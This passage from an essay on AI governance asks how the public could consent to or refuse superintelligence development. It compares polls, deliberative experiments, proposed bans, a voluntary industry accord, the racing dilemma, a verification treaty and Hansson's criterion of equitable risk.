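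These results conflict less than they seem to, because the polls asked different questions. CBS asked about stopping AI altogether, which would include AI used for translation and cancer screening. Data for Progress tested a package, so a voter who liked the pause but doubted the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The Future of Life Institute's survey let people choose "only once it is safe", and less than a third chose "never". A government could therefore get an apparent mandate for or against a ban by choosing which answers to offer.

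Polls also leave most of the world out. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France for *Politico*. In every country, between 45% and 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. The poll did not cover poor countries like the one where Idris lives. Yet in a June survey of 3,488 American adults, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 51% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% thought it would narrow it.

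### Why an opinion isn't an answer

Georgette Malette carried a signed card on which she refused blood transfusions, as an instruction to whoever treated her. If she had instead told a pollster that she disapproved of transfusions, her doctor would have learned something about her wishes, but she would not have refused treatment, because she would only have been giving her opinion.

Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should go ahead hasn't given permission either. Her answer doesn't change what a company may do, and she doesn't believe it does. Even if she meant to give permission, she couldn't give it for the 130,000 or so other adults she represents in a national sample of 2,000. For the same reasons, someone who answers "never" hasn't vetoed superintelligence.

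Polls can still count against a company that relies on hypothetical consent. If the company claims that the public would agree, but most people who read a balanced description say they want it to stop or wait, it needs to explain why it knows better. A favourable poll would help the company less, because it would still have to ask the public for consent.

### Asking people how AI should behave

Organisers can get more considered answers by giving people time to think and talk. Researchers have tried this several times on the topic of AI, though usually to ask how AI should behave.

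In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted online on short statements and added their own, producing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

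The result suggests that ordinary people can write workable rules for AI. But the organisers asked for rules for a chatbot, so they assumed there would be one. A participant could have written that Anthropic should not build stronger models, but that answer would not fit in a set of instructions for a chatbot.

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps people deliberate. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of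 the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also tried it in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

Those participants discussed matters such as the voting age and immigration, not whether to build superintelligence, though the same method could be used for that question. If an AI developer ran the machine, its own model would be drafting the public's verdict on the developer, and AI systems are already persuasive enough to make that worrying. The researchers acknowledged that their system did not check facts, and participants in such a debate would badly need fact-checking.

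The Collective Intelligence Project has also run the Global Dialogues since 2024. Each round recruits roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries, who answer survey questions and vote on one another's written responses. The project has reported that participants tend to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. Most questions have been about people's hopes and fears, whom they trust, and which uses of AI they would accept. These questions come closer to whether AI should exist in a given role, and the participants come from far more places than in most polls, but no developer has promised to stop if they say no.

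Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* made a related complaint in 2023, that public debate covered how to control a superhuman intelligence but not whether anybody wanted one. A citizens' assembly could consider that question. In 2016, Ireland convened 99 randomly selected citizens to consider its constitutional ban on most abortions. They heard experts and campaigners over several weekends and recommended change, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly mainly provided careful deliberation, while the referendum gave every voter a say. A majority voting no would have kept the ban in place.

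### A statement, two bills and an accord

By late 2026, whether to build superintelligence had become a political question. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed.

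The second condition is unusual because it would keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. This gives the public something like a collective veto. But the statement doesn't specify which public must buy in or how to measure buy-in. If 70% of Americans were in favour and 70% of Indians were against, both sides could cite the statement in support. Buy-in is also a weaker standard than consent, since people can accept a project merely because they expect it to happen. In the institute's own survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI.

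Legislators in Britain and the United States then proposed bans, though neither government supported one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government refused, although it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but bills of this type rarely become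 law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Sanders later renewed his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams.

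If either bill passed, elected representatives whom voters could replace would have decided whether companies may build superintelligence. A later legislature could also repeal the ban, even if it was described as permanent. Neither bill would settle whether people consented, but a legislature doesn't need everyone's consent to refuse permission, because refusing exposes nobody to the danger it forbids.

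A British precedent shows how a legislature might set such a limit early. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker recalled the committee on human fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. It proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old, well before anyone could keep embryos alive that long in a laboratory. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, before researchers had a finished experiment to defend, and can still change it.

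The White House took a different approach on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and six technology executives signed what it called an Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

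AI risk was not a central issue in the 2024 election, and 67% of adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which weakens any claim that he signed the accord on behalf of the Americans who elected him. The companies could only promise to restrain themselves. The accord takes their plans as given and concerns how they should carry them out. Collective Constitutional AI took the chatbot as given in a similar way, but it included members of the public, and none took part in the accord.

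### If a careful developer asks, will a careless one win?

A common objection to asking permission is that it takes time, and a rival who asks nobody will use that time to build superintelligence first. People would then face the same danger without having had a vote, and probably from a less careful developer.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this before criticising it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best humans at every mental task. Suppose our country and a rival must each decide whether to race for it. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to our country and the second is its value to the rival. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

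| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives us 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So we should race whatever the rival does, and the rival should reason the same way. Both countries end up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that stops to hold a referendum seems only to hand victory to the other side.

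Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the table undercounts the danger of racing. A country that hurries is more likely to lose control of its own system or provoke a war, and it may not dominate the others even if it wins. Suppose this reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and the value of racing together from 2 to 1. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits if we do. On average, our country gets

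waiting: 3 × *p*

racing: 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Waiting is better if 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, if *p* is above one half. With these invented figures, we should race only if we expect the rival to race. A government can raise *p*, for example by negotiating or by letting inspectors in.

Verification is central to the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They concede much of the objection, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors could check compliance because training the strongest models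 takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few suppliers can make. No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 high-end chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

The treaty would have its own problem of consent. The two governments, one of which is not democratic, would initially control its executive council, and the coalition might impose sanctions on countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, doesn't want a global regulator either, and suggests in *Superintelligent AI is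 an extinction risk. We must ban it* that strong countries ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. A few governments would then be deciding for the world, though they would be doing so to prevent a danger rather than to create one.

The objection also assumes that it matters who builds superintelligence first. It would matter greatly if only a careful developer could control the system. But if nobody can control it, as Yampolskiy believes, it would not protect anyone for a careful developer to build it first. Sobel makes this argument on PoliticsHome, writing that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as the others.

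The public is divided on whether America should try to develop AI before China. In the 2023 AI Policy Institute poll that Vox reported, most respondents rejected each of five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does. In the CBS poll three years later, most thought that the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The CBS poll was about AI in general, so someone could consistently hold both views.

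At its strongest, the objection shows that a country might be justified in racing without asking anyone if a dangerous rival were close behind and no agreement were possible. Like the army officer's justification at the flooding river, this one would depend on the emergency. A developer who relied on it would have to show that the rival was close and that the developer had tried to reach an agreement. The developer would have no excuse for continuing to race once the rival offered to stop.

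### Hansson's alternative

Sven Ove Hansson, who rejected informed consent for risks to whole groups, had already proposed another test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people. Without exceptions, this right would rule out ordinary activities such as driving a car or heating a house with a wood stove, so he looks for exceptions that each exposed person has reason to accept.

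Hansson's simplest case is an exchange of risks. A motorist may put her neighbour at some risk because he may put her at a similar risk when he drives. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A man benefits from a factory that slightly endangers a farmer, and the farmer uses pesticides that slightly endanger the man. Nobody could negotiate all these exchanges one by one, so Hansson proposes a general rule that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if, and only if, the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

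This standard requires more than a net benefit but less than consent. A factory whose benefits outweigh its harms still fails the standard if all the harm falls on one village that gets nothing. But a man who hates cars may still have to accept the ordinary risks of traffic.

AI companies might say that superintelligence meets the test, since it could cure Idris's diseases as well as their own. They would have to ensure that he actually got the cures and show that hurrying was to his advantage, which it wouldn't be if he could have the same cures a few years later at a much lower risk. The requirement of equity is harder to meet. Motorists impose roughly equal risks on one another, but Idris poses no comparable risk to an AI company, and its shareholders would collect most of the profit. The companies could reduce this inequity by sharing ownership and accepting strict liability for harm,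 though liability couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction.

Hansson's criterion needs somebody to judge whether a system is equitable, and the companies shouldn't judge their own case. A public body could do it if the people at risk had a say in its decisions and it could turn a project down. Voters would then use his criterion to judge whether the system is equitable.

### Comparing the procedures

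The scores below run from 0 (none) to 3 (full) and apply to a decision about building superintelligence. They are rough judgements about each procedure as it usually works. Information is how well participants understand the decision, and power to refuse is whether their refusal would stop the project. Coverage is the share of the people at risk who take part or are represented. Reversibility is whether participants could later change their answer and so change the outcome. It falls to 0 for every procedure once somebody launches a system that no one can switch off. The scores shouldn't be added up, because an assembly's knowledge doesn't make up for its lack of power.

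| Procedure | Information | Power to refuse | Coverage | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product use | 0: the terms of service concern the product | 0: a user can leave, but the project continues | 1: customers only | 0: cancelling doesn't remove the risk |
| Polls | 1: a short description at most | 0: nobody has to act on the result | 1: samples, mostly from rich countries | 1: opinions can change, with only indirect effects |
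| Assemblies | 3: weeks of evidence and discussion | 1: only if a government agrees to follow them | 1: a small group, usually from one country | 1: organisers can reconvene them |
| National votes | 2: a long campaign, though often a misleading one | 2: a majority can stop projects at home, but one person can't | 1: the adult citizens of one country | 2: a later vote can end a ban or a pause |
| Treaties | 2: negotiators know a lot, most citizens little | 2: major powers can block a project, small states rarely can | 2: potentially most states, but some governments don't represent their people | 2: states can amend a treaty or leave, though slowly |
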